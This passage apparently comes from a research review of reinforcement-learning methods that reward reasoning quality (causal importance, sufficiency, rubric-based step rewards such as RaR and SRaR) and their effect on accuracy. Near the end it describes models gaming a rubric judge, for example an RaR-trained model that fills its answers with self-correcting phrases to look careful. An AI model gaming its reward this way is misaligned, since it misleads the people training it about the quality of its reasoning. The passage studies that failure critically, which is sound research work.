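They wanted reasoning that a reader could check and that the model actually used. The sufficiency score measures whether a reader could check it. To measure whether the model used it, they cut the reasoning off at various points, made the model answer early, and compared the probability of its final answer with the probability after the full reasoning. The causal importance score is the average difference. It is near 0 if the model had settled on its answer before reasoning.

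Training a 3-billion-parameter model on the outcome reward alone lowered the causal importance of its reasoning on 19 of 40 tasks and the sufficiency of its reasoning on 17. Yu and colleagues then added one of the two scores to the outcome reward, for both right and wrong answers, with weights of up to 1. Both scores improved whichever one they added, and final accuracy stayed about the same. A weight of 1 gave the best balance.

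Causal importance is always below 1, so it preserves success dominance on tasks with only right and wrong answers, meaning every right answer still scores higher than every wrong one. Sufficiency is either 0 or 1, so a wrong answer with clear reasoning ties with a right answer whose reasoning is unclear. Some of the tasks also give partial credit, and on those a mediocre answer can outscore a perfect one under either score. Accuracy held up anyway, which suggests that clear reasoning and right answers mostly went together on these tasks.

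The evidence is better for causal importance than for sufficiency. Yu and colleagues repeated the causal importance run with three more seeds, at a weight of 0.8, and final accuracy again matched outcome-only training. But the outcome-only model learned faster at first and was ahead at step 30, so the extra score may have slowed progress at each update without changing which policy was best. Yu and colleagues couldn't afford more seeds for sufficiency because every score requires calls to a commercial model. Neither score reliably helped on tasks where the starting model was almost never right. Breaking ties among failures teaches a model to present its reasoning better, which doesn't help if it doesn't know how to solve the problem.

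Wang and colleagues trained on reasoning quality without using correctness. They sampled 20 answers to each prompt and paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one. They then trained the model to prefer the higher-scoring answer using direct preference optimization, which learns from pairs instead of rewards. This gave better results than pairing a random right answer with a random wrong one. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained 8.8 points on MATH500 and 7.1 on a test of predicting what code does.

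Success dominance fails completely in this design because the preferred answer can be wrong. The design probably works because the score tends to choose right answers, as the selection test showed. The comparison also doesn't purely test reasoning against correctness, because the coherence rating comes from a model almost nine times the size of the one being trained. The quality pairs therefore contain information that the right-or-wrong pairs lack.

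### Whole answers and single steps

Rubrics are lists of criteria for a particular problem, such as "multiplies the two equations" or "forgets the factor of one half". Rubrics as Rewards (RaR) combines a judge's verdicts on these criteria into one score for the whole answer. Xie and colleagues argue that a single score credits the wrong steps. In 1,000 solutions, they found that 18% of the steps in right answers were wrong and 50% of those in wrong answers were right.

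The SRaR method assigns each rubric criterion to the step it concerns. It compares the rubric credit for that step across eight answers to the same problem and adds the normalized result to the advantage of every word in the step. The table compares average accuracy on six mathematical benchmarks. DAPO is a version of GRPO that uses only outcome rewards.

| Training | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
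| None | 53.4% | 54.6% |
| Outcome only (DAPO) | 67.3% | 72.3% |
| Rubric score for the whole answer (RaR) | 69.0% | 73.1% |
| Rubric score for each step (SRaR) | 72.5% | 75.8% |

SRaR can give rubric credit to wrong answers as well as right ones, and by design it breaks the rule that nothing in a wrong answer should get a positive advantage. Suppose four of the eight answers are right, so each wrong answer has an outcome advantage of −1. If a wrong answer is the only one to earn credit at some step, that step gets an extra 2.65 and ends up at +1.65. This makes sense if the step is correct, but if the judge is mistaken, training reinforces an error.

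The rubric verdicts correlated with correctness. Right answers met 74% of the recommended criteria, and wrong answers met 25%. But this comparison pooled different problems, so part of the gap may exist only because easy problems are easier to solve by the recommended method.

Contrary to what Xie and colleagues say, a model can raise its advantage by gaming the rubric even when the outcome and rubric parts are normalized separately, because the rubric part is still added to the total. When they merged the two parts, accuracy fell by only 0.5 points, less than the 1.7 points they lost by switching to a different judge. Normalizing across answers mattered far more. Without it, accuracy dropped to 56.8%, and the model began putting its whole solution into a single step.

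They also report that RaR encourages endless self-correction, with 48% of its answers on AIME 2025 looping, compared with 27% for SRaR. But the untrained model looped in 57% of its answers, so RaR didn't raise the overall rate. The kind of looping did change. The untrained model used fewer than one self-correcting phrase per answer on average, while the RaR model used 25, which is consistent with a model that has learned to look careful to the judge. The looping comparison lacks an outcome-only control ($\lambda = 0$), which would have separated the effect of the rubric from that of reinforcement learning in general.

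GPT-5 wrote the rubrics after seeing right and wrong solutions to each problem, so the rubric runs, unlike the outcome-only runs, also drew on a stronger model's knowledge of how to solve the problems. Some of the gain over DAPO may come from that knowledge rather than from scoring quality.

*CRoS* (2026) is more cautious and gives its reasoning bonus only to right answers, which it ranks within each group by how much the reasoning contributed to the answer. The bonus therefore can't lift a wrong answer above a right one, although a separate format reward still could if its weight were too large. According to its title, the method improves both accuracy and the faithfulness of the reasoning.

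None of these experiments compares the same model trained on the same reasoning score with and without the restriction to right answers. The closest evidence comes from other scores. In the GDPO experiments, giving the easier reward only when the harder one reached a threshold worked better than changing the weights. Restricting length penalties to right answers also helped, but didn't always prevent a collapse. A developer would have to run the comparison for reasoning scores, using the same judge, weight and estimator in both versions and several seeds of each. Two more runs, one with only the outcome reward and one with random scores added, would show how much of any gain came from the score itself.
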